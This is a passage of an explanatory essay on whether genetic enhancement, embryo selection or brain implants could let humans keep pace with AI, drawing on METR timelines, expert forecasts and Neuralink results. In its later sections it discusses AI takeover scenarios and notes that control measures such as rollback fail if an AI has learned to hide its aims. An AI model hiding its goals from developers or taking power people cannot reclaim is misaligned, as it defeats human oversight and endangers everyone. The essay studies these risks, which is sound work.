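Embryo selection would also affect few children. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that IVF accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023. If every one of those children had gained 5 points, the average for all children born that year would have risen by 0.13 points. Even in families that used selection, a gain of 7 points per generation would amount to less than 0.3 points a year, and it would arrive only when the children grew up.

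### Many rounds of selection

Before these products existed, Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, asked what selection could achieve if prediction were much better. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that parents could know it exactly. These assumptions are equivalent to an R² of 0.50 in the formula. The other two columns show the gain at lower accuracies.

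| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's gain | Gain if R² is 0.19 | Gain if R² is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 10.9 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain in intelligence, so adding rounds of selection is more effective than adding embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would raise IQ by under 65 points after five generations and under 130 after ten. These are upper limits, because each round reduces the genetic variation available to the next. Ten generations of ordinary parenthood would take centuries. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

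Lab-grown eggs and sperm could remove the wait between rounds of embryo selection. Scientists would turn cells from an adult into stem cells, and those into eggs or sperm. They would make a batch of embryos, select the best one, take stem cells from it and grow those into the eggs or sperm for the next batch. Nobody would have to be born until the last round. The people who supplied the first cells would be the child's distant ancestors rather than its parents, and laboratories would have to use cells from several families to avoid severe inbreeding.

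Shulman and Bostrom thought that the technology for growing eggs and sperm in a laboratory had been progressing rapidly and could make very large changes possible if it worked in humans. Five years later, Karavani and colleagues judged that it was not close to use in human reproduction. Researchers would need to grow human eggs and sperm that reliably lead to healthy children, and then show that errors don't build up over several rounds in a dish.

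The genetic scores would also have to improve. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit near others that do. Each round of reproduction reshuffles the DNA and breaks some of those links, so a score gradually loses accuracy unless researchers rebuild it. *Science fictions* reports that in UK Biobank families, variants that go with higher ability in the children who inherit them tend to go with lower ability in the children of parents who carry them but don't pass them on. The essay tentatively attributes this to some hidden bias in the data. If the effect is real, part of the gain in one generation could reverse in the next, and someone running ten rounds of reproduction in a laboratory would find out only after the resulting child had grown up.

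### Editing many variants at once

Editing doesn't depend on which embryos a couple happens to produce. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated how lifetime disease risk would change if doctors edited ten variants in an embryo. They used variants that large studies had linked to common diseases and assumed that those variants really cause the diseases. The risk of Alzheimer's disease fell from 5 per cent to under 0.6, of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2, and of coronary artery disease from 6 per cent to 0.1. The risk of depression fell by a smaller proportion, from 15 per cent to 9.

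Some of these reductions are so large because rare protective variants already exist and most embryos lack them. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. Intelligence is a less promising target. Visscher and colleagues report that variants linked to complex traits typically shift them by less than 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. If each edit added the full 0.15 points, a hundred would add 15, provided every edit hit its target and the effects added up.

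Nobody can make a hundred precise edits to an embryo. Visscher and colleagues think it may become possible in about 30 years to edit tens or hundreds of variants, but they call the whole idea speculative. Today's editing tools sometimes change the wrong piece of DNA, and the risk grows with the number of edits. In an embryo, such a mistake would be heritable.

Researchers also don't know which variants to edit. A score can work with a variant that only sits near the one that affects the trait, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA. Editing changes only the chosen letter, so changing a neighbour would do nothing useful and might do harm. If half the edits for a trait like IQ hit such neighbours, half the expected gain would disappear. Better embryo selection therefore doesn't automatically lead to enhancement by editing.

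Doctors already edit DNA in patients' body cells, and these changes aren't passed on to their descendants. Regulators have approved one such treatment for sickle cell disease. If this kind of editing worked for intelligence, adults could benefit without waiting for a new generation, but Visscher and colleagues point out that brain tissue is hard to reach. An adult's brain has also finished most of its development, and many of the variants that affect intelligence may act before birth or in childhood.

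### Is there room for 100 standard deviations?

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Hsu (2014) estimates that human intelligence could rise by about 100 standard deviations, but gives no timescale. The estimate matters to anyone who thinks biology could eventually keep up with machines. Hsu supposes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that their effects add up. In any one person most of the good and bad variants cancel out, so people differ much less than they could. One standard deviation corresponds to only about √10,000, or 100, extra favourable variants. Hsu guesses that John von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, which would take about 600. Someone with all the favourable variants would have thousands more, and on this reckoning would be about 100 standard deviations above average. In Nautilus, Hsu translated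 this into an IQ of over 1,000.

For simplicity, Hsu left out how common the variants are, but this greatly affects the estimate. Another example in the same notes assumes that the harmful version of each variant has a frequency of 10 per cent. An average person then carries 1,000 harmful variants, and someone three standard deviations above average carries 900. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, so removing all 1,000 would raise intelligence by about 30 standard deviations. The figure of 100 is right if good and bad versions are equally common, but Hsu's data suggested that the bad ones are mostly rare. The figure of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, because the signal behind it was smaller than the statistical noise.

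Thirty standard deviations would still be 450 IQ points, so it matters more whether the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Hsu has good evidence that they do among people alive today. Relatives resemble each other in intelligence roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as expected if the effects simply add. Evolution also favours variants that help regardless of what else is in the genome, because reproduction breaks up combinations of variants.

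But nearly everyone in Hsu's example carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and the improved person would carry none. Almost any curve looks straight between 900 and 1,100. If each additional variant did a little more damage than the one before, so that total damage grew with the square of their number, the effect within that range would be hard to tell apart from simple addition. Yet removing all the variants would bring only half the predicted gain, about 15 standard deviations instead of 30. A different curve could make the gain larger than predicted. Data on living people can't show which curve is right, although skull size, energy use and the speed of neurons give some reason to expect a shortfall.

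Hsu replies that breeders have already gone far outside the natural range. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains with the most and the least oil differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. These examples make it hard to believe that human intelligence is already at its genetic limit. But breeders worked one generation at a time and could discard plants and animals that turned out badly, which nobody may do with children. The two maize strains were also bred in opposite directions, so neither moved 32 standard deviations from the start. And laying so many eggs leaves hens with fragile bones, because the shells use up so much calcium.

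Raising intelligence genetically could also harm people, since most variants affect more than one trait. Karavani and colleagues note that the genetics of higher IQ are associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. These effects are within the normal range. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive, and that new combinations of variants could affect development before birth in ways that are very hard to predict. As a precaution, they discuss copying only combinations that already occur in healthy people. By their estimate, about one person in two billion carries all ten of the protective variants against Alzheimer's disease. This precaution could allow much disease prevention, but it would rule out raising intelligence 30 standard deviations beyond that of anyone who has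 ever lived.

It is also unclear what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, because IQ measures how a person compares with other people, and only a handful of people on Earth are even six standard deviations above average. Genetics could probably produce people several standard deviations above today's average, and perhaps some well beyond von Neumann, but neither 100 nor 30 standard deviations is a reliable estimate of the limit.

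### What companies can do now

Embryo selection for intelligence is legal and sold in the United States. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for health risks as well as height, longevity and IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening at this time, even for disease, but its advice is not law. Many other countries allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider banning polygenic selection and perhaps later allow it, cautiously, for serious diseases that begin late in life.

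The rules on editing are much stricter. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for three years. American law forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would do so. Companies can still do laboratory research, and some people fear that clinics will open in countries with looser rules.

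Two American start-ups, Preventive in San Francisco and Origin Genomics in New York, are working towards editing embryos. Cathy Tie founded Origin in 2026, after an earlier company, Manhattan Genomics, closed. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* describes how Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry harmful mutations, then test which editing tools can correct the mutations. One couple donated three embryos because the wife has an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF, they had found one embryo without the mutation but lost the pregnancy. Editing would help such couples by repairing embryos they would otherwise have to reject.

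In its launch statement, Origin Genomics limits its research to severe inherited diseases. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that companies in this field are not being honest and are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies this about Origin. Others openly hope to engineer smarter and stronger people, including some who attended a meeting in June 2025 described by Undark. The Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit with ties to a community that worries about AI, held the meeting for investors, scientists and prospective parents. Hsu told the attendees that historians would highlight the meeting as the time when humans took control of their own evolution.

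Competition between countries could weaken the legal bans. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed, and suggest that governments might allow it for fear of falling behind. But changing the law would not solve the scientific problems. Origin is trying to correct single mutations whose effects doctors understand well, and even that has not yet been proven safe. Enhancing intelligence would take hundreds of edits to variants that researchers mostly haven't identified.

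## If AI arrives first, is the contest already decided?

A child selected as an embryo in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047 or 2048. If AI keeps improving as fast as it has recently, it will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person a year by autumn 2028, when that child is still a baby. Genetic enhancement would then come far too late to compete. A panel of AI experts is more cautious and expects AI that outperforms most professionals at almost any desk job to arrive around 2050. If the panel is right, AI of that kind and genetically enhanced adults will arrive at about the same time.

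### Comparing the dates

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may need much less time.

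In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long. Reaching a horizon of that length would take about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at that rate.

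When AI reaches the working year depends more on how fast horizons grow than on the 27-hour figure. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, AI would get there only 12 months later. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every 7 months, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, and at that pace AI would reach the working year in mid-2030. It would take until the child's twentieth birthday only if each doubling took about 40 months.

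The same essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. That hasn't obviously happened yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. Growth could also speed up, because AI now helps to build AI. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

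A more serious doubt is whether time horizons cover the abilities that matter. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR's original tasks differed from real work in ways METR itself acknowledged. A computer could score every answer automatically, the models didn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks penalised mistakes. Someone running a company or an army faces the opposite conditions. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, with mixed results. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, and are getting better at work that is hard to score. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical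 arguments.

Work inside AI companies is probably a better guide than any test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, and finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. If AI reached a 2,000-hour horizon in 2028, we would therefore learn a lot about its ability to do well-specified programming and much less about its ability in management, diplomacy or war.

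The experts' forecast concerns a much broader set of abilities. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do better on at least 90 per cent of the professional's non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and that of superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, was 2047. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

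AI could dominate scientific research and still fail this demanding standard because the best human teachers or therapists were better. The panel was probably also too cautious about the near term. In April and May 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours. That is some reason to lean towards an earlier date, though it doesn't discredit a forecast for 2050.

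The forecasters' definition also measures people by their performance in 2025, a kind of comparison that the moving-baseline argument criticises. This hardly matters here, because embryo selection adds only a few IQ points and few parents use it. A 20-year-old is also not usually a researcher, and a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* puts the wait at 20 to 25 years. So if AI and the selected child arrived together, the child's generation would be much like the one before it.

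Anyone who hopes to compete with AI would need much stronger enhancement. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, estimates that it will take 15 to 30 years to develop and widely deploy lab-grown eggs and sperm, artificial wombs and reliable gene editing. The enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to achieve anything important. Beren's total is 40 to 50 years.

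| Event | Date | Age of a child born in early 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a 2,000-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 | Under 1 |
| AI reaches a 2,000-hour horizon, doubling every 7 months | Mid-2030 | 2 |
| Experts give a 25 per cent chance of broad professional-level AI by this date | 2039 | 11 |
| Superforecasters' median for broad professional-level AI | 2047 | 19 |
| Experts' median for broad professional-level AI | 2050 | 22 |
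| Strongly enhanced people transform research, on Beren's estimate | 2065–2075 | 37–47 |

### Could adults be enhanced sooner?

Drugs or gene therapy for adults would remove the 20-year wait. Existing stimulants such as modafinil can keep a tired person alert for hours, but they do little to raise the test scores of healthy, rested people, and no known drug turns an average researcher into an exceptional one.

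Gene therapy has already produced impressive results outside the brain. Undark describes a boy born in 2024 with a rare metabolic disorder. Doctors in Philadelphia made him a custom treatment that rewrote a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. But gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, and in 2022 a 27-year-old man died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy adult who wanted a higher IQ would be taking them for an unproven benefit. The treatment would also require far more edits, and the brain is harder to reach than the liver.

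Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, explains in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) why he doesn't expect adult enhancement to be quicker. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with intelligence by studying the many people already alive, whereas someone who tried a new treatment on an adult's brain would wait perhaps a year for one data point. Animals are of little help except for testing safety, since no measure of their intelligence carries over well to people. A person might also need years to develop the new ways of thinking that a treatment made possible. Each experiment would have to build on the last, so he expects the work to take decades.

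Benson-Tilsen is committed to the genetic route, but he says he would probably switch if someone started a Manhattan Project-scale programme to enhance adults. His argument about slow experiments is convincing. A treatment that took 20 years to develop would arrive in 2046, barely before a child selected in 2027 had grown up.

### Does enhancement come too late to matter?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom thought that genetic selection could eventually produce people well beyond today's most able, but that machines have far greater potential. He also thought that smarter scientists would bring machine superintelligence sooner. On this view, biological enhancement might change how people reach superintelligence, but it wouldn't be a lasting alternative to machines.

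Enhancement will come too late only if AI becomes decisive before enhanced people grow up and nobody stops it. Benson-Tilsen uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can improve itself and probably take over the world. If AGI comes within 15 years, he considers genetic enhancement "almost totally useless". But he doubts that anyone should be confident it will come that soon. He argues that today's models mostly reproduce skills that people had already written down, and that they need far more examples than people do to learn something new.

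METR's failed attempt to get useful new tests from AI fits this picture. On the other hand, Hsu's physics paper took its central idea from a model, which is hard to describe as reproducing a known skill. Benson-Tilsen's case doesn't require him to be right about present models, however, because he also offers a calculation for people who expect AGI soon. Suppose that each year, if AGI hasn't yet arrived, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will. The chance that it still hasn't come after *t* years is 0.95 to the power *t*. If enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra effort now could bring that forward to 40, the benefit is

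0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05

That is a reduction of 5 percentage points in the risk of disaster, even though AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years. If the annual chance of AGI arriving is 10 per cent, the reduction is still about 1 point. The child selected in 2027 will be 20 in 2048. By the same formula, the chance that AGI won't have arrived by then is about 34 per cent if the annual chance is 5 per cent, and 11 per cent if it is 10.

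This is a good reply to the view that enhancement is worthless because AGI will probably come first. But the benefit is 5 points only if enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one in five chance, it would be 1 point. The formula also leaves out ordinary researchers, who would have 40 years to make AGI safe if it took that long to arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks they would fail anyway, and compares the task to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. The value of enhancement therefore depends on AI safety being too hard for people as they are but possible for somewhat more capable ones.

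The late arrival of human enhancement also matters less if people keep control of AI that is more capable than they are. People would still set their own goals, and enhanced people who grew up later might help them keep doing so. AI's early lead decides the contest only if it turns into power that people can't take back.

### Holding AI back

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to make an AI want what its makers intend (the alignment problem). In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies the book, they suggest that governments shut down the leading AI companies to give biologists time to make people smarter. Enhanced researchers could then solve alignment.

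They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they understood how to make gold and could not tell that they didn't. Failed experiments normally expose such mistakes, but a first failure with superintelligence might leave no chance for another attempt. They hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't. This is plausible but hard to establish, since nobody has met such a person. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as they point out, but he also spent decades on a unified theory without success.

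The plan needs a very long pause. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, a level he would expect one person in a trillion to reach. Embryo selection as sold today adds half a standard deviation at best. On Beren's estimates, the pause would have to last until at least the 2060s, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced researchers to have years or decades after that to work on the problem. A more optimistic reply beneath Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in 5 to 10 years. Even then, children enhanced this way would not be adults before the 2050s.

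No pause that long is expected. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after a series of hacking incidents in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Many people would not have predicted support from three rivals, but a voluntary slowdown is far weaker than closing the companies for a generation.

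A ban would also become harder to enforce with time. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes huge training runs, which inspectors can find by their chips and electricity use, from theoretical work that anyone can do on an ordinary computer. A treaty might stop the training runs while theorists kept finding ways to build AI with less computing power. After 40 years, someone might be able to build a dangerous system without a data centre large enough for inspectors to find.

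Benson-Tilsen doesn't see this as a reason to give up on enhancement, because a pause only postpones the danger if nobody uses it to work towards a permanent solution. If enhancement is that solution, getting it a year sooner helps as much as extending the pause by a year. This reasoning makes sense if someone achieves a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement is no substitute for one and isn't a plan "that can run alongside AI development".

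Beren objects that enhanced people might be harder to trust than AI. Developers can copy an AI system, pause it, return it to an earlier state, examine its reasoning and control everything it learns from, but they cannot do any of this with a person. People are known to scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Breeding for good character would take about 20 years per experiment, and the same problem would arise again with every child because no two people are alike.

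Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as the rest of us. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. The two sides are partly discussing different plans. Beren imagines spending a trillion dollars a year on 10 million superhuman children ($100,000 each), who would soon run the economy. A research team of a few hundred would be far less dangerous, though it could still seize power if it alone could build superintelligence.

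Beren's list of ways to control AI also matters only if developers can tell from the behaviour they observe whether a system is safe. They can return an AI to an earlier state when they notice something wrong, but they will see no reason to do so if it has learned to hide its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly worry that people aren't good enough at judging whether a system is safe. If they are right, more control over AI doesn't make up for poor judgement, but smarter people might judge better.

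### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

Enhanced people would choose their own careers, and many might go into AI. Benson-Tilsen makes this case against his own project at length. He had argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the danger. Nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would make them safer, he wrote, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the best. He also argued that building something beneficial takes more understanding than building something destructive, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open. And AI researchers don't want to die, he reasoned, so smarter ones might see the danger and stop.

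*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the opposite case. Research on making AI more capable offers money and status, and researchers get quick feedback because they can try many ideas at once. Alignment research has fewer useful experiments, and people have to understand a long series of failed approaches before they can contribute. Regulation would gain even less from extra brainpower, because it depends on explaining the danger to politicians and voters, most of whom are already alive and unenhanced, and giving them time to take it in.

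A simple ratio shows what enhancement would have to achieve. Suppose that at today's pace it would take 20 years to build superintelligence and 60 years to learn how to make it safe. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, superintelligence takes 10 years and safety takes 30. Safety still loses, and everyone has lost 10 years. To finish first, safety research has to speed up more than three times as much as the research that makes AI more capable. In general, if capability work needs *C* years and safety work needs *S*, and enhancement speeds them up by factors of *c* and *s*, safety comes first only if

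s / c > S / C

A pause works by keeping *c* small, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want one first. Without a pause, the outcome depends on what enhanced people decide to do, and the behavior of intelligent people today is discouraging. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Many may never have thought seriously about those dangers, but people who build AI have heard the warnings, and most continue building it.

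The type of enhancement also matters. Benson-Tilsen suggests that large numbers of fairly intelligent people speed up capability research, while alignment benefits mainly from a few extraordinary ones. If he is right, embryo selection as companies now sell it is the wrong kind for his purpose. It mostly yields more people like today's most able, which would help the companies building AI more than the people trying to make it safe.

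However, if AI becomes superintelligent in the 2030s, children selected in 2027 will be too young to have contributed. They could speed up its arrival only if AI progress is slow, or if a pause holds until they grow up and then breaks down. In the nearer future, the expectation of enhanced people might matter more than the children themselves. Benson-Tilsen notes that AI companies might hurry if they expected enhanced rivals or regulators, and that countries might do the same if others were enhancing their populations. He also thinks that a credible plan for curing diseases with human genius would weaken the main public argument for building AGI, though he doesn't expect the effect to be very large.

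### Letting AI do the enhancing

A more hopeful possibility is that building AI first is the fastest way to get better biology, if that is what people need. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly estimates that technology as a whole could advance by a century in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers.

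Even if AI sped up research on genetic enhancement, enhanced children would still take as long to grow up. Suppose that AI able to replace researchers arrives in 2030 and makes strong genetic enhancement safe by 2040. The first people to benefit would be 20 in 2060, by which time AI would have had another 30 years to improve. Amodei described this kind of limit when he noted that cells and animals develop at their own speed however clever the researcher is. For people to catch up within a few years, AI would therefore have to enhance or upload adults. Yudkowsky told Stock in 2002 that uploading might be too hard for people but not for machines, and the same might be true of rewiring an adult brain.

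All this requires an AI whose goal is to help people, or one that reliably obeys people who want to help. Stock was willing to assume that machines would be helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that nobody knows how to make them so. If that is right, people can't rely on a superintelligence to make them smart enough to solve the alignment problem, because they would have to solve it before they could safely accept the help. If they had already solved it, enhancement would be one of the benefits of AI, like a cure for cancer. People might value it greatly, but they would no longer need it to stay in control, and the AI would still be more capable than they were.

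Weaker AI could help without raising this difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that systems specialised in biotechnology might speed up enhancement during a shutdown. They doubt that, without a shutdown, even people enhanced well past Einstein's level could solve alignment quickly enough to win an arms race. The time available depends on which estimate of AI progress is right. If METR's trend holds, AI's time horizon will reach a working year in 22 months, too soon for two consecutive year-long experiments of the kind Benson-Tilsen describes on adult brains. If the experts' median estimate of 2050 is right, biologists will have more than two decades with increasingly capable AI to help them, and adult enhancement could advance considerably.

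## Can people merge with AI through brain implants or brain emulation?

A brain implant can start working in an adult within weeks of surgery, so it avoids the 20-year wait that genetic enhancement requires. People with paralysis already use implants to control a computer about as fast as others do with a mouse. Merging with AI would take much more, because the person and the AI would have to act as one system. Elon Musk argues that a fast enough implant would achieve this, but he assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type, and most of the evidence contradicts that assumption. Running a copy of the brain on a computer might overcome the limit on how fast people think, but nobody has managed to do this even with a mouse brain.

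### Why merge at all?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He concluded that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", since it would put people and AI on the same team. Otherwise, he thought, humanity might be a "biological bootloader", a term taken from the small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

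Altman wrote that a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. This kind of merging is obviously feasible, but it doesn't give people and AI the same interests. In the same post, Altman complains that he got addicted to the internet and found its algorithms very hard to resist. Moving an algorithm from a phone to an implant wouldn't change whose interests it serves. His argument is a reason to want AI that cares about people, whether or not it is connected to their brains.

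Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, worries more about speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote his explanation that Neuralink exists to let people be "symbiotic with AI". On communicating with computers by hand, Musk said, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

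1. To stay relevant, people will have to exchange information with AI much faster than they do now.
2. People take in far more than they can put out, because their eyes are fast and their fingers and voices are slow.
3. Their thoughts form much faster than their fingers or voices can express them.
4. An implant could carry those thoughts straight to a computer.
5. So a fast enough implant would keep people relevant.

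Kurzweil's forecast that people will become mostly nonbiological depends on a fast link between brain and computer, because a powerful computer counts as part of a person only if the two are in very close contact.

If the third premise is false, a faster implant has little to transmit. The fifth doesn't quite follow even if the others are true, because someone who communicates quickly with a much more capable system may still have little to tell it.

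### From neurons to commands

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode has to be very close to detect the change. *The Merge*, Vance's story in LIFE magazine, describes how the first Neuralink patient, Noland Arbaugh, got his implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

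Many times a second, the implant counts how often neurons fire near each electrode and sends the counts to a computer. In a typical training session, the participant watches a cursor move and tries to move a paralysed hand along with it, while the computer learns which patterns of firing go with which direction. After that, the computer can move the cursor to match the firing. According to Tesla Mag's (2026) survey of Neuralink's announcements, the company's participants start by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

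Speech decoding works in much the same way. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Nick and Harrell describe how Casey Harrell writes with four arrays of electrodes in his motor cortex. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that breaks the connections between brain and muscle. When he tries to speak, his mouth doesn't move reliably, but his motor cortex still produces the commands, and software turns them into words. He has used the system almost every day for nearly two years.

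These devices read the brain's commands to the muscles, not thoughts in general, so the user still has to decide what to say and then try to say it.

Ultrasound interfaces send sound waves into the brain and measure the echoes from moving blood. Active neurons draw more blood, so the echoes show which areas are active. This method can cover a large region without putting anything into the brain tissue. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, so the signal is far slower than the neurons' firing. The skull also distorts sound so much that the best images need a window in the bone. Focused ultrasound can also change how neurons behave, so the same technology might one day write to the brain as well as read from it.

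### What Neuralink has achieved

Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by 28 January 2026, up from 12 the previous September (Reuters, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*, 2026). The company measures cursor control in bits per second, using a game where the player clicks the highlighted square in a large grid. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits. A person who does that once a second without mistakes reaches about 10 bits per second.

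Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Tesla Mag reports that several participants with the company's implant have reached that range and that one passed 10 in his first week. But mouse scores vary a lot with the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse on its own pointing tasks, and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery. A fair comparison between an implant and a mouse therefore has to use the same test for both.

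Some participants type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Decoding attempted speech is faster. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink's target is 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation.

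In October 2026 Neuralink described a better way to train its decoders. Brain signals drift, so a decoder that works well today may soon need recalibrating. The company had more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants' daily lives, without labels for what each person was trying to do, and it trained models to find recurring patterns in them. Decoders built on these models kept working for weeks without recalibration, and one set a record of 11.32 bits per second. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* adds that a model trained on one participant beat another participant's existing decoder, although the company had kept 99 per cent of the model unchanged. If this holds for more people, each new patient could benefit from data collected from earlier patients.

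Brain implants have improved, but the best user's speed is still only slightly above the range for an ordinary computer mouse. In August 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. A million would be about 88,000 times the present record, and fewer than three of the five years remain. On 30 October 2026, Musk made the more modest forecast that the implant would overtake the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

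Neuralink has come closest to merging a person with AI in a prototype from the same month. The company's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer speak. By the end, when he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, the AI agent Grok would carry out the task on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has tested this with only one participant and has published no detailed figures on its speed or accuracy.

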